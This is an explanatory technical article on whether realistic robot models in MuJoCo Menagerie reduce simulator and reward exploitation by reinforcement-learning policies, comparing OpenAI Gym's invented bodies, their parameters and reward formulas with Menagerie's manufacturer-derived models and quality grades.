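# Realistic robot models in MuJoCo Menagerie and whether they reduce simulator exploitation

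## What a simulated robot model specifies and what a policy can exploit

MuJoCo is a physics engine that simulates how jointed bodies move and touch one another. Robotics researchers use it for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries movements in simulation, receives a numerical reward at every step, and adjusts a controller to collect more reward. The controller is called the policy, and it is a function from observations (such as joint angles and body tilt) to actions (motor commands). The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Much of the early work used models that match no real machine, such as the Ant and HalfCheetah in OpenAI Gym. MuJoCo Menagerie, a library from Google DeepMind, offers models of real robots. *From Simulation to Reality* (Zakka, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the library's makers, reports that it contains 65 models, including arms, hands,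 quadrupeds, humanoids and drones.

Policies trained in simulation sometimes earn high return through an exploit, meaning behavior that takes advantage of a fault in the simulation or the reward without showing the skill the designer intended. The question here is whether a more faithful robot model stops a policy from earning reward through movement that is impossible for a real machine, or useless. The difference between impossible and useless movement matters for the answer.

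### What the file holds

MJCF, MuJoCo's XML format for robots and their scenes, describes a robot as a tree of nested bodies. For example, the torso contains the thigh, and the thigh contains the shin. Each body moves with its parent except in the directions a joint frees. A body without a joint is welded to its parent, according to MuJoCo's *Modeling* guide. Every moving body has a mass and an inertia, which is its resistance to changes in rotation.

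A joint has a range (the angles it may take), damping (a torque that opposes motion in proportion to speed), friction loss (dry friction, which resists movement even before it starts) and armature (the inertia added by the motor's spinning rotor). Electric motors usually spin much faster than the joints they drive, and the gearing between them multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* gives the example of a ratio of 3, which multiplies the inertia by 9. A ratio of 10 would multiply it by 100, so even a small rotor can account for a good part of the inertia the motor has to accelerate.

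The file also lists the robot's actuators, with their gears or gains and torque limits, and its shapes. Some shapes are only for display. The shapes the contact solver uses make up the collision geometry, which is usually simpler than the displayed robot.

Most of these entries are optional. The reference manual gives the values that apply when the author of a model leaves them out:

| Entry | Value if omitted | What the simulated robot gains or loses |
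| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint range | no limit | the joint can turn without end |
| Joint damping | 0 | no drag at speed |
| Friction loss | 0 | the smallest torque starts a movement |
| Armature | 0 | the motor's rotor has no inertia |
| Mass and inertia | computed from the shapes at 1,000 kg/m³ | every link has the density of water |
| Sliding friction | 1 | feet and fingers grip firmly |
| Torque limit at the joint | none | only a limit on the actuator itself can hold the torque down |

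The omissions mostly err in the policy's favor. A joint without friction or rotor inertia accelerates faster for the same torque than a real one does. (Missing armature also makes a simulation less stable, so the modeler may notice that one before any policy profits from it.)

The effect of a robot file's friction settings depends partly on the scene around the robot. When two shapes touch, the engine uses the larger of their two friction coefficients, unless one shape has a higher priority. If a foot has a measured coefficient of 0.6 and the floor has the default of 1, the contact between them will have a coefficient of 1.

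### From the file to a movement

MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the manual on the underlying mathematics, gives the equation of motion in joint coordinates:

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here v̇ stands for the joint accelerations. M is the inertia matrix, which depends on the robot's posture and combines link masses, link inertias and armature. c is the sum of gravity, Coriolis and centrifugal forces. τ is the total torque from actuators, springs and damping, and f contains the constraint forces from contacts, joint limits and dry friction. The matrix Jᵀ converts these constraint forces into joint torques. Once the engine has found f, it computes the acceleration, v̇ = M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀ f − c), and steps the simulation forward.

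The policy acts on this equation only through τ. How it does so depends on the actuator. For an ordinary actuator with one input, the engine computes a force p from the command u, the length l of the transmission and its rate of change l̇:

p = a u + b₀ + b₁ l + b₂ l̇

On a hinge joint with a gear of 1, l is simply the joint angle q. Set all three b coefficients to zero and p = a u remains, a direct-torque actuator. The policy then picks a torque at every control step, and nothing in the actuator prevents it from jumping between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. Set a = kp, b₁ = −kp and b₂ = −kv instead, with b₀ at zero, and the same formula becomes

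p = kp (u − q) − kv q̇

which is PD control. The command u is now a desired angle. The torque grows with the gap between desired and actual position, minus a damping term on joint velocity. An actuator of this sort is a position servo. It changes what the policy learns, since the gains kp and kv now sit between its decision and the motion, and a real joint with other gains will answer the same command differently.

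A servo does not by itself keep torques realistic. The hardware interface documentation for ros2_control, a framework for connecting control software to robots, includes a sample position actuator with a position gain (kp) of 25,000 and a permitted command range from 0 to 2. If the joint is a hinge, a gap of 0.1 radian between the target and actual angles produces 2,500 newton-metres of torque before damping, far more than most robot joints can produce. The command range limits only the target angle. Clamping the command limits the torque of a direct-torque motor, but a servo needs a separate limit on either the actuator's output or the joint. The joint is the better place when several simulated actuators represent one physical motor.

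### Soft contact

MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly. At each step it finds the contact forces by solving an optimization problem that weighs departure from free motion against violation of the contact constraints. Contacts would become perfectly hard if the problem's regularizing term went to zero, but MuJoCo always keeps that term positive.

Two groups of solver settings determine how much overlap remains. One contains a time constant and a damping ratio, which govern how quickly a contact pushes the bodies apart. The other sets the impedance d, a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the constraint. With constant impedance, the depth r at which a body comes to rest is

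r = a₀ (1 − d) · (time constant)² · (damping ratio)²

where a₀ is the acceleration that the body would have without the contact. The defaults are a time constant of 0.02 seconds, a damping ratio of 1 and an impedance that rises from 0.9 to 0.95 as the overlap grows. Taking 0.9 throughout, a body resting under gravity sinks about 0.4 millimetres into the floor. Double the time constant and it sinks 1.6.

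Overlap between touching bodies in MuJoCo is not in itself a defect. The MuJoCo developers argue that hard contact is also an approximation, that all real materials give a little, and that designers usually make the touching parts of a robot soft. Overlap becomes a problem when the settings don't match the material and a policy gains from the mismatch. A similar problem can occur at joint limits, because the solver treats them as frictionless contacts. The constraints are soft, so "in principle any configuration is feasible", according to the MuJoCo guide, and an overly strong motor can press a joint past the end of its range.

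### Why optimization finds the errors

An engineer who designs a gait by hand may never come across a fault in the contact model. Training, however, tries an enormous number of movements and keeps those that score well in the simulator, including any that do so only because of such a fault.

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score can overstate its performance even when the simulator is right on average. In a toy example, two policies are each truly worth 10 points, and the simulator's error either adds 2 points to each score or subtracts 2, independently and with equal chance. Each score is unbiased, but the higher of the two averages 11, because it is 8 only when both errors are negative. With ten such policies the best score averages almost 12, so a longer search makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

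Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They write ξ for the physical parameters of the simulated world (masses, friction coefficients, delays), θ for the parameters of the policy and J(θ, ξ) for its expected return. Training draws n settings of ξ and maximizes the average return over them, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

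E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The left term is the score that training reaches, averaged over possible draws, and the right term is the best true score that any policy could achieve across the whole distribution. The left term is never smaller, because the best policy's average over n draws is an unbiased estimate of its true score, and the maximum over all policies is at least as high as that average in every set of draws. On average, training overstates the selected policy's true score by at least the difference between the two terms, since that score cannot exceed the best one.

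In their example, a passenger in a catapult lands at random on Mars or Venus and must set the spring to minimize the expected height of the flight. Gravity and the spring's properties differ between the planets. If Mars comes up more often in a few trials than its true probability predicts, the best setting for those trials favors Mars, and its score in them overestimates how well it would perform under the true probabilities.

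The theorem treats the real world as another draw from the distribution used in training, so it does not cover a contact solver that is wrong in the same way in every draw. Muratore and colleagues also write that a learning algorithm will use a flawed physics model whenever this improves the simulated result, but they give no inequality for this broader claim. The claim is still plausible, because the optimizer has no information that would distinguish an error in the simulator from accurate physics.

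They also show that the upper bound on the remaining performance loss shrinks, in expectation, as the number of sampled settings grows. This supports domain randomization, the practice of varying physical parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on one exact value. Policies trained in their randomized simulator ran on a real ball-balancing plate and a real cart-and-pole without further training. Randomization complicates the comparison of robot models because it may stop a policy from exploiting a wrong parameter value even if nobody has corrected it.

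*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for data-driven optimization in general, where it is called the optimizer's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports simulations in which an assignment policy is evaluated with the same prediction model that helped choose it. This overstated the policy's performance moderately with two statistical methods and extremely with a third, gradient boosting. For one of the two moderate methods, refitting the model on resampled data did not reduce the bias. For the same reason, a high return in the training simulator is weak evidence that a policy works well, and checking it requires another simulator or the robot itself.

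### Model error, engine error and reward error

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of why simulated and real robots behave differently, warns that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". Within dynamics, it distinguishes between wrong parameters, simplified contact models, and the numerical methods that advance the simulation in time. This section uses those three categories and adds the reward as a fourth.

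A model error is a wrong or missing value in the robot's description. Zakka gives the example of a hollow mesh used for collision. The contact solver needs convex shapes, which have no hollows, so MuJoCo fills the mesh in without warning. A cupped gripper becomes solid, and a policy could learn to balance an object on a surface that the real gripper lacks. Zakka writes that an error in the file "changes the dynamics the policy learns to exploit". Some model errors have no simple correction. For example, the file may give a torque limit as a single constant, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a real motor's torque drops with its battery's voltage.

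An engine error is a fault in how the physics engine computes motion or contact, regardless of which robot is loaded. In one example from the MuJoCo manual, the simulation of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges under the Euler integrator, the default method for stepping through time, while two other integrators handle it well. The manual also warns that a certain treatment of gyroscopic forces can add energy to fast-spinning bodies. Neither example involves a learned policy, but a reward for speed would reinforce a policy that found a way to gain energy like this.

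A policy can exploit a reward error even if the simulated physics is perfect. Suppose the designer of a walking task rewards only the torso's forward speed. The robot can then collect that reward by throwing itself forward and tumbling instead of walking, and a real robot could do the same.

This last case shows why failure on hardware is a poor measure of exploitation. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. A tumbling policy may have no gap because it tumbles equally well in both. A policy may also fail on the robot because of a sensor delay that it never exploited. A good transfer result is therefore evidence against exploits of model and engine errors, but it provides little evidence about exploits of the reward.

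The cases test the prediction that replacing an invented robot with a realistic one can remove only model errors, so faults in the engine and the reward should remain. However, MJCF files can also set the integrator and time step, so a new file may change the engine's behavior as well as the robot. Any improvement from those settings is an engine improvement, even though it comes from the robot's file. A realistic torque limit might also make a somersault impossible while the reward still favors it, in which case the reward error would remain but the policy could not exploit it.

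A clean test would change only the robot's body, keep the reward, action interface, termination rule and randomization fixed, and count exploits before and after. No published study appears to have done this. The evidence comes from comparisons that change several of these at once, with the invented bodies of OpenAI Gym as the baseline.

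## Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid: the bodies in OpenAI Gym

OpenAI's Gym library has offered movement tasks in MuJoCo since 2016, and hundreds or possibly thousands of papers have used them to compare learning algorithms. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announces the current version of these tasks in Gymnasium, Gym's successor. It dates the robot models to around 2012 and calls them "not realistic relative to actual robot systems". Each new release has improved the software but kept the same robot models.

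None of these bodies copies a real machine, and most began as test problems in control research. The Ant, which has four legs and eight motors, comes from a paper by Schulman and colleagues on learning continuous control, according to *Ant*, a page of the Farama Foundation's manual for Gymnasium. The manual's *Half Cheetah* page traces that body to Wawrzyński's work on a cat-like runner. Erez, Tassa and Todorov developed the one-legged Hopper and the Humanoid for studies of trajectory planning, according to the manual's pages on those two bodies.

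Walker2d is the Hopper with a second leg. The blogger bailiping (2020) reprinted several of the older Gym files in *Mujoco*. In those files, the two figures' torsos, thighs and shins have the same dimensions to the centimetre. According to a comment in the Walker2d file, its maker copied the first leg and renamed the parts.

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d also move in only two dimensions. Their torsos can move forward, move up and pitch, but they have no joint that lets them tip sideways. A policy for these bodies therefore never has to learn to balance sideways, which a real two-legged robot must do at every step.

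### Mass, motors and armature

The Ant stands 75 cm tall and weighs 910.88 grams, less than a litre of water. Its torso weighs 327.25 grams and each leg 145.91. The planar figures are heavier. The Walker2d file specifies capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) at the density of water, for a total of about 23.7 kg. The Hopper's capsules have the same density and weigh about 15.8 kg, a third of which is in the foot.

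The joint values in the files are mostly round numbers, which suggests that someone picked them to make the simulation behave well. The table's values for Walker2d and HumanoidStandup, in which the Humanoid has to get up from the floor, come from bailiping's copies. The cheetah values come from a Hugging Face file for a related family of DeepMind tasks, so Gymnasium's HalfCheetah may have different values.

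| Model | Armature (kg·m²) | Damping (N·m·s/rad) | Spring stiffness (N·m/rad) | Sliding friction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9, but 1.9 at the left foot |
| HumanoidStandup, waist and legs | 0.006 to 0.02 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 20 | 1 |
| Cheetah, default values | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.4 |

The cheetah file also fixes the total mass at 14 kg, regardless of what its shapes would weigh. HumanoidStandup has springs at the waist and hips that pull each joint back toward a rest position. They help hold the body's posture, and the reward does not penalize the policy for their torque. The Hopper's foot has a friction coefficient of 2.0, twice the engine's default.

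For most of these bodies, an action is a command that the actuator multiplies by its gear to produce a torque. The manual lists these actions as torques between −1 and 1 newton-metre, so a reader could easily underestimate the motors. In the Walker2d file, the gear is 100 at all six joints, so a command of 1 produces 100 N·m, or 4.2 N·m per kilogram of the robot.

Such a motor moves a light part very fast. The shape of the Walker2d's foot gives it an inertia of about 0.056 kg·m² around the ankle. If the shin stays still and nothing else acts on the foot, full torque accelerates it at 1,800 radians per second squared without armature. The file's armature of 0.01 makes little difference, lowering this to 1,500. At that lower acceleration, the foot crosses its whole 90-degree range in about 45 milliseconds, which is less than six of the policy's decision intervals.

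It matters a great deal in the Ant if its armature is large. Farama's page gives the range of the Ant's commands but neither its gear nor its armature, so take a gear of 150 and an armature of 1 kg·m² as working assumptions. One motor can then produce 150 N·m, or 165 N·m per kilogram of robot, which is 39 times the Walker2d's figure. (Torque per kilogram is a crude measure, since a longer leg needs more torque to push equally hard.)

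Suppose the torso stays still and one leg swings freely. Putting the leg's whole mass half a metre from the joint gives it a rough inertia of 0.036 kg·m². Its acceleration at full torque is

without armature: 150 / 0.036 ≈ 4,100 rad/s²

with armature: 150 / (0.036 + 1) ≈ 145 rad/s²

The armature slows the leg by a factor of 28. Someone watching only the leg swing would guess that its motor produces about 5 N·m.

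The armature masks the motor's strength less when the leg pushes off the ground. At half a metre from the joint, 150 N·m becomes a force of 300 newtons, while the Ant weighs about 9 newtons. Without armature, this force would accelerate the body at 330 m/s², or 34 times gravity. At that distance, the armature acts like an extra 4 kg, which reduces the acceleration to about 61 m/s², still six times gravity from just one of the Ant's eight motors. If the foot presses against something that doesn't move, the armature has no effect, because rotor inertia resists only changes of speed.

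So an oversized armature partly offsets an oversized motor, more in some movements than in others. Giving the Ant a realistic armature without also correcting the motor would make it more able to move in ways a real robot could not. Modelers have to correct motor strength and armature together, which is one reason to take both values from the same real actuator.

### What happens when the torque limits change

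Farzad Abdolhosseini (2019) tested the effect of motor strength by multiplying the default torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6 and training policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Higher limits gave higher returns. As the limits fell, training more often got stuck in a poor solution, and below some threshold the figure failed to walk at all. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) summarize the experiment in *Learning to Locomote*.

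The first result shows that policies use extra strength when they have it, but not that they use it to exploit the simulator. A stronger motor can raise the return by allowing either a faster ordinary run or a gait no machine could perform. Reda and colleagues write that high limits tend to produce unnatural behavior, but their result is about return, and they did not count unnatural gaits.

The failures at low limits suggest that comparisons with a realistic robot can mislead. A new body with weaker motors may score lower because an exploit has gone or because the policy never learned to walk, and the return alone isn't enough to determine which. Reda and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them during training, so that the policy first finds a workable gait and then has to perform it with less torque. The final limit could then be realistic without hindering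 early learning.

### What the rewards pay for

Correcting the motors does not change the reward. In the formulas below, v is forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared commands. The formulas use Gymnasium's current defaults, except for Walker2d, where they come from bailiping's older copy. An episode lasts 1,000 decisions unless a rule ends it sooner.

| Body | Reward at each step | Cost of full effort at every joint | What ends the episode early |
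| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost | 4 | torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| HalfCheetah | v − 0.1‖a‖² | 0.6 | nothing |
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 0.003 | height below 0.7 m or tilt beyond 0.2 rad |
| Walker2d | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 0.006 | height outside 0.8 to 2.0 m or tilt beyond 1 rad |
| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | 0.27 | torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

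The constant at the start of four of the formulas is the survival bonus, called the healthy reward in the manual, which the robot receives for not having fallen.

The third column shows how little most of these rewards discourage violent effort. A Hopper that drives all three motors at full command loses 0.003 per step, which it recovers by moving 3 millimetres per second faster. The Humanoid recovers its loss with an extra 0.22 metres per second. Only the Ant loses a lot, and it would have to move 4 metres per second faster to recover it. The Ant's contact cost is much weaker. The environment clips each of the 78 contact-force values to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so the contact cost can never exceed 0.039 per step, however hard the feet hit the ground.

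HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, no posture term and no rule that ends the episode. If it flips over and moves along on its back, it earns the same reward as it would upright at the same speed and effort. The error is in the reward, so a realistic quadruped under the same reward could do the same if its legs can push while it lies upside down.

The Ant's height rule catches more, but it doesn't check orientation, so an inverted Ant remains healthy as long as its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high. The Humanoid's rule also checks only height. Running backward, shuffling sideways and hopping on one leg all earn full reward if the torso stays above a metre and the body advances in the right direction. The reward formula has no term for a human gait, so a designer who wants one has to add a term for it.

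The Humanoid also earns reward by standing still, because it gets 5 points per step for not falling, or 5,000 over a full episode. Walking at 1 metre per second adds only 1.25 points per step, so it would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from moving forward as from not falling.

Reda and colleagues tested this trade-off on a Walker2D in PyBullet, a different physics engine. They trained policies with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, repeated each setting ten times, and scored every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. The figure balanced without ever stepping forward when the bonus was too large, and had trouble discovering a walk and just fell forward when there was none. They also cite Henderson and colleagues, and Mania and colleagues, who used simple random search, as evidence that the bonus can trap some algorithms.

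The balancing figure is the best documented exploit of the group, and the reward alone causes it. An unwanted gait therefore needs a diagnosis before anyone tries to fix it with a better robot model. The diagnoses for the behaviors that these files and formulas allow are as follows.

| Behavior | Kind of error | Effect of a more realistic body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2D balances without stepping | reward | remains |
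| HalfCheetah travels on its back | reward | remains if the new legs can do it |
| Ant moves while inverted | reward | remains unless the new shape or height range prevents it |
| Humanoid runs backward or sideways | reward | remains, though joint limits may rule out some gaits |
| Walker2d relies on extra grip at its left foot | model | disappears |
| Motors throw the body around | model | shrinks with true torque limits |

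Only the first row describes behavior reported from an experiment. The other five follow from the formulas and the files, which don't show how often trained policies behave this way. None of the six depends on an engine error, though the tasks have some protection against such errors. The Ant's episode ends if any value in its state stops being finite, and the Hopper's ends if a joint angle or any velocity passes 100 in either direction, which would catch many simulations that have become unstable. HalfCheetah has no such check, so a policy that found a way to gain energy from the solver could keep collecting reward until the episode's time limit.

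### When the action interface changes as well

The Gym bodies all take direct torque commands. Many models of real robots instead take target positions, from which a PD controller computes the torque. Reda and colleagues compared the two on their PyBullet figures and found that target positions often sped up early learning but could lead to a lower final return. Policies that used target positions were also more likely to end up standing still. A constant set of target angles holds the figure in a stable pose, and the policy receives the survival bonus for every step it stays there.

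If a real robot model replaces an invented body and stands still where the old one ran, the cause may be the PD controller and the bonus together, not the masses or joint limits. To get their Walker2D past this problem, Reda and colleagues first trained it from a wide range of starting poses, then returned to the standard start.

The starting pose generally affected the score. Their Walker2D policy earned a return of 2,459 from the usual narrow set of starting positions. The same kind of policy earned 10 from poses spread over the full range of the joints, while one trained on those wide starts earned 585. HalfCheetah's return dropped by about a quarter in the same test, from 2,808 to 2,118. Reda and colleagues attribute HalfCheetah's greater tolerance to its stability after a fall. A high return on Walker2D is therefore weak evidence that the policy can walk from other poses, whether or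 not its body is realistic.

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) suspected that odd movements were a form of overfitting, in which a policy finds a peculiar solution that works in only one setting. They kept the reward simple, mostly forward speed, and varied the terrain with hurdles, gaps, walls and platforms. Their walker, a planar figure with six torque-driven joints like Walker2d, learned to jump and crouch without a special reward for either.

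It also learned to clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The designers wanted this, so it isn't a reward error, but it could still be an exploit of the simulator. Whether a real machine of that size could make the jump depends on its motors, and the simulated figure has no real counterpart to compare it with. Varied terrain can eliminate gaits that work only on flat ground, but it doesn't correct a motor that is too strong, and hurdles may even reward the policy for using one.

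### HalfCheetah without a learned controller

HalfCheetah can also run with very little control. In May 2024 the programmer araffin, in *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators*, posted a controller of a few dozen lines that contains no neural network and ignores the state of the torso. Each of the six joints follows its own sine wave:

q_target = A sin θ + c

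The amplitude A, the offset c and the starting phase differ from joint to joint. The phase θ advances at 3.9 cycles per second when sin θ is positive, which the code treats as the leg's swing, and at 4.6 cycles per second otherwise, when the leg pushes against the ground. A full stride takes about 0.24 seconds. A PD controller with a position gain of 1 and a damping gain of 0.05 turns each target into a command, which the code clips to the permitted range of −1 to 1.

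The code is open-loop in the sense that the rhythm never changes in response to what happens, even if the cheetah stumbles. The only feedback is the PD controller's reading of joint angles and speeds. About twenty numbers define the whole gait, whereas a typical learned policy has thousands of weights.

The title claims that this solves the task, but the code comes with no score. The code is still useful for checking what the task requires. HalfCheetah can't fall sideways and no fall ends its episode, so a fixed rhythm can move it a long way forward. A policy with a high return on HalfCheetah may therefore have learned to coordinate its legs without learning to balance.

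The oscillators also leave an optimizer far fewer odd movements to exploit than free torque commands do, because they confine the targets to smooth waves at a fixed rhythm. This restriction comes from the controller, so it would work on an invented body as well as a real one. The torques can still be large. With a gain of 1, an error of 1 radian calls for full motor torque before damping, and the largest wave has an amplitude of 1.9 radians.

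### What version 5 fixed

These experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and use algorithms such as PPO and TD3. The Farama Foundation itself says that methods of that generation can solve even the hardest Gym tasks. The bodies and most of the formulas are still in use, though, and version 5 of the environments, released with Gymnasium 1.0, shows which faults the maintainers considered bugs.

One was a model error in Walker2d, whose right foot had a friction coefficient of 0.9 and left foot 1.9, as bailiping's copy also shows. This was probably a mistake made when the leg was copied. MuJoCo uses the larger coefficient of a touching pair, so the left foot could push backward about twice as hard as the right before slipping. Version 5 gives both feet a coefficient of 1.9, so a policy can no longer favor one foot for its friction. But 1.9 is far above MuJoCo's default of 1, and a policy can now rely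 on unusually good grip at every step.

Two other fixes concern the reward. Earlier versions gave the survival bonus even on a step in which the robot had fallen. The usual termination rule then ended the episode, so the error added only one step's bonus, at most 5 points for the Humanoid. Farama nevertheless reports that the correction speeds up learning. The second fix restores the contact cost, which a bug had held at zero in version 4 of the Humanoid. Policies trained in that version received no contact penalty, however hard the robot hit the ground. In the Ant, version 4 left the contact cost out by default and version 5 always includes it, though still with the low ceiling described above.

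These repairs also complicate comparisons between papers. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page warns that training performance differs between versions 4 and 5 for most environments. Gym had already changed the Humanoid's body slightly in release 0.21, and results from before and after that release are not comparable. A difference between an old score for an invented body and a new score for a real robot may therefore be due to a bug fix.

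HalfCheetah behaves identically in versions 4 and 5. It still has no posture term and never terminates, and the maintainers evidently regard this as part of the task. In Ant and Humanoid, torso height is still the only test for a fall. Version 5 did not replace any of the bodies.

It added the option to load a different robot file, such as one from MuJoCo Menagerie, into the Ant or Humanoid task. Farama demonstrates this with several real robots, including the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped. The Go1 runs under the Ant's reward formula, but the user adjusts the height range and control cost as well as changing the robot. The height range has to change because a shorter robot would otherwise count as fallen while standing. Changing the control cost is optional, but its weight can affect the gait that training finds.

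## MuJoCo Menagerie: sources of the parameters, modelling rules and quality grades

The Go1 that Farama loads into the Ant task comes from MuJoCo Menagerie, a library created because such files were hard to find and hard to trust. Before 2022, a researcher who wanted a real robot in MuJoCo would usually search GitHub for a model someone else had built, and Zakka writes that the check against the hardware was often cursory. Robot makers did publish descriptions in URDF, an XML format common in robotics software, but these were spread across hundreds of repositories and followed different conventions. MJCF had no equivalent collection. If one lab's file made a motor too strong, every project that copied the file would have the same error, and readers could not detect it from the published results.

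The library started small. Weights & Biases' *DeepMind Releases MuJoCo Menagerie, Collection Of Simulated Robots For MuJoCo* counted eight robots at the launch in September 2022. MuJoCo's *Models*, an early gallery page, shows the two-legged Cassie, three quadrupeds (Unitree's A1 and ANYbotics' ANYmal B and C), a Shadow hand, a Robotiq gripper, and arms from Franka and Universal Robots. Zakka's thesis gives the following counts for 2026:

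| Category | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulator arms | 22 |
| Humanoids | 12 |
| Quadrupeds and bipeds | 9 |
| Dexterous hands and grippers | 8 |
| Mobile manipulators | 6 |
| Educational and biological models | 5 |
| Aerial vehicles | 2 |
| Two-armed platforms | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

By early 2026 the repository had about 3,400 GitHub stars and citations in 66 published works. Zakka, who maintains the library, takes this as a sign that it met a need. A file with many users has more people who may notice a mistake, but popularity is not evidence that the masses and torque limits are right.

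### Values from the manufacturer

The library's first rule is that a model's geometry must trace back to an official source, either the manufacturer's CAD (the drawings from which the company builds the robot) or a URDF that the manufacturer publishes. Franka, Flexiv, I2RT and PAL Robotics now contribute models of their own robots. The link masses also come from CAD, so a thigh has the mass its designers calculated, whereas Walker2d gives it the mass of a capsule of water.

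Turning a CAD design into a working MJCF file takes a lot of manual work. Hello Robot, which makes the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, estimates that its model took about a year of on-and-off work with Google DeepMind. The team started with a URDF exported from the design program SolidWorks, with the links' positions and orientations corrected by hand. MuJoCo converted this into a first MJCF file. The team then colored the meshes in a graphics program and cut the important collision meshes into convex pieces.

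Each of these steps can introduce errors that were not in the CAD. Menagerie therefore requires every model to have a README that lists the steps, the hardware revision and any known limitations. Users can also pin the version of the file that an experiment used. This matters for reinforcement learning because a later correction to a motor or a foot can change the return even if the training code stays the same.

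### Drawn shapes, collision shapes and the convex hull

Menagerie keeps display shapes separate from collision geometry. The manufacturer's detailed meshes have their contact settings at zero, so they generate no contacts. Videos of trained policies normally show only these meshes, so a foot that seems to sink into the floor may be resting on its collision shape. Switching the display to the collision shapes is therefore a necessary first check on any suspected contact exploit.

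Separate collision shapes are necessary because MuJoCo silently replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. This fills in any hollows, such as the inside of the cupped gripper mentioned earlier. For example, an L-shaped link made of two bars, each 30 cm long on the outside and 5 cm thick, covers 275 cm² when seen from the side. Its hull also includes the triangle between the bars and covers 587.5 cm², so more than half of the shape used by the solver is empty space on the real robot.

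A convex hull never removes material from a part, but it fills in hollows, such as the triangle between the arms of an L. A policy could learn to prop the robot on that triangle, and the real robot would drop. The drawn mesh still shows the original L, so the added material isn't visible. The error can also lower the return. If a hook becomes a solid lump, the simulated arm can't use it to pull a handle that the real arm could pull. Training steers the policy away from movements that the filled-in space hinders and keeps the ones it helps.

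Menagerie's modelers avoid this in two ways. Where a link's shape allows it, they use boxes, spheres and capsules, which are fast to compute and touch other shapes at a small number of well-defined points. The fingertip of the Franka Panda arm, for instance, has a box-shaped pad measuring 17 by 8 by 17 millimetres. For more complicated links, they run V-HACD or CoACD, two programs that split a mesh into convex pieces, which the solver then handles separately. The L above would become two bars with nothing between them, and the Panda's fifth link becomes three pieces. *obj2mjcf*, the tool that processed meshes for the library, can do the splitting automatically.

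The split is only approximate for curved parts, and using more pieces takes more computation. ros2_control's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries* gives priority to the parts of an object that the robot will interact with. Filling a hollow in a gripper changes the task, but filling one inside a torso does no harm if nothing reaches it.

Bugs in the physics engine can still affect a model with good collision shapes. For example, MuJoCo had a bug, since fixed, in how it computed the convex hull of a collision mesh.

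### Explicit motor and joint values

Menagerie models must also include explicit values for armature, joint friction or damping, and command and force limits. This avoids MuJoCo's zero defaults, but a modeler can still enter the wrong values.

*Flexiv Robotics Rizon4 Description (MJCF)*, the README for an industrial arm, shows how such numbers come about. The arm has motors of three sizes, and the file limits their joints to 123, 64 and 39 N·m. Each joint also has a position servo, whose gains the modeler computed from two formulas:

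kp = M ω²

kv = 2 ζ M ω

M is the inertia the joint moves when the arm is in its home posture. ω is the natural frequency, which sets how quickly the joint responds, and ζ is the damping ratio. The modeler set ζ to 1, so that the joint reaches its target without overshooting, and picked frequencies of 1.5, 2 and 6 Hz for the three motor sizes. With these values, each motor reaches its torque limit when the joint is about 10 degrees from its target.

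For the largest motors, 123 N·m at 10 degrees gives a position gain of about 700 N·m per radian. A gap of 0.1 radian between the target and actual positions then produces 70 N·m, compared with 2,500 N·m in the ros2_control example. A policy can still command full torque by setting a distant target, but the 123 N·m limit prevents a class of impossible throws and jerks.

None of this required recording the real arm's motion. The torque limits are plausible for the hardware, while the gains follow from how a modeler decided the arm should respond. The real arm's controller may respond faster or slower. Even in simulation, the response will match the formula only near the home posture, because M changes when the arm folds or stretches.

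All Menagerie models also use the implicitfast integrator, which handles the damping in position servos better than MuJoCo's default integrator. Replacing the Ant with a Menagerie quadruped may therefore change the integrator as well as the robot. The floor is in a separate scene file, so a researcher who writes a new scene can undo the modeler's choice of foot friction.

### The grades from A+ to C

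The README of Google DeepMind's MuJoCo Menagerie long included a grade for each model. The version considered here covers 30 models. It lists Unitree's G1 humanoid, added on 20 May 2024, but not Boston Dynamics' Spot, added on 31 May, so it dates from late May.

| Grade | Definition | Models | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | values come from proper system identification | 1 | Robotis OP3 |
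| A | values are realistic, but nobody has properly identified them | 8 | Shadow hand, ANYmal B, ALOHA 2 |
| B | stable, but some values are unrealistic | 14 | Unitree Go1, H1 and G1, Franka Panda, ANYmal C |
| C | stable only under some conditions, with much to improve | 7 | Cassie, Allegro hand, UR10e |

System identification means fitting a model's parameters to measurements from the real machine. Only the OP3, a small humanoid, had reached that standard. Fourteen of the 30 models held a B, including all five of Unitree's legged robots, and another seven held a C. The library's own makers therefore judged that most of its models fell short of "realistic".

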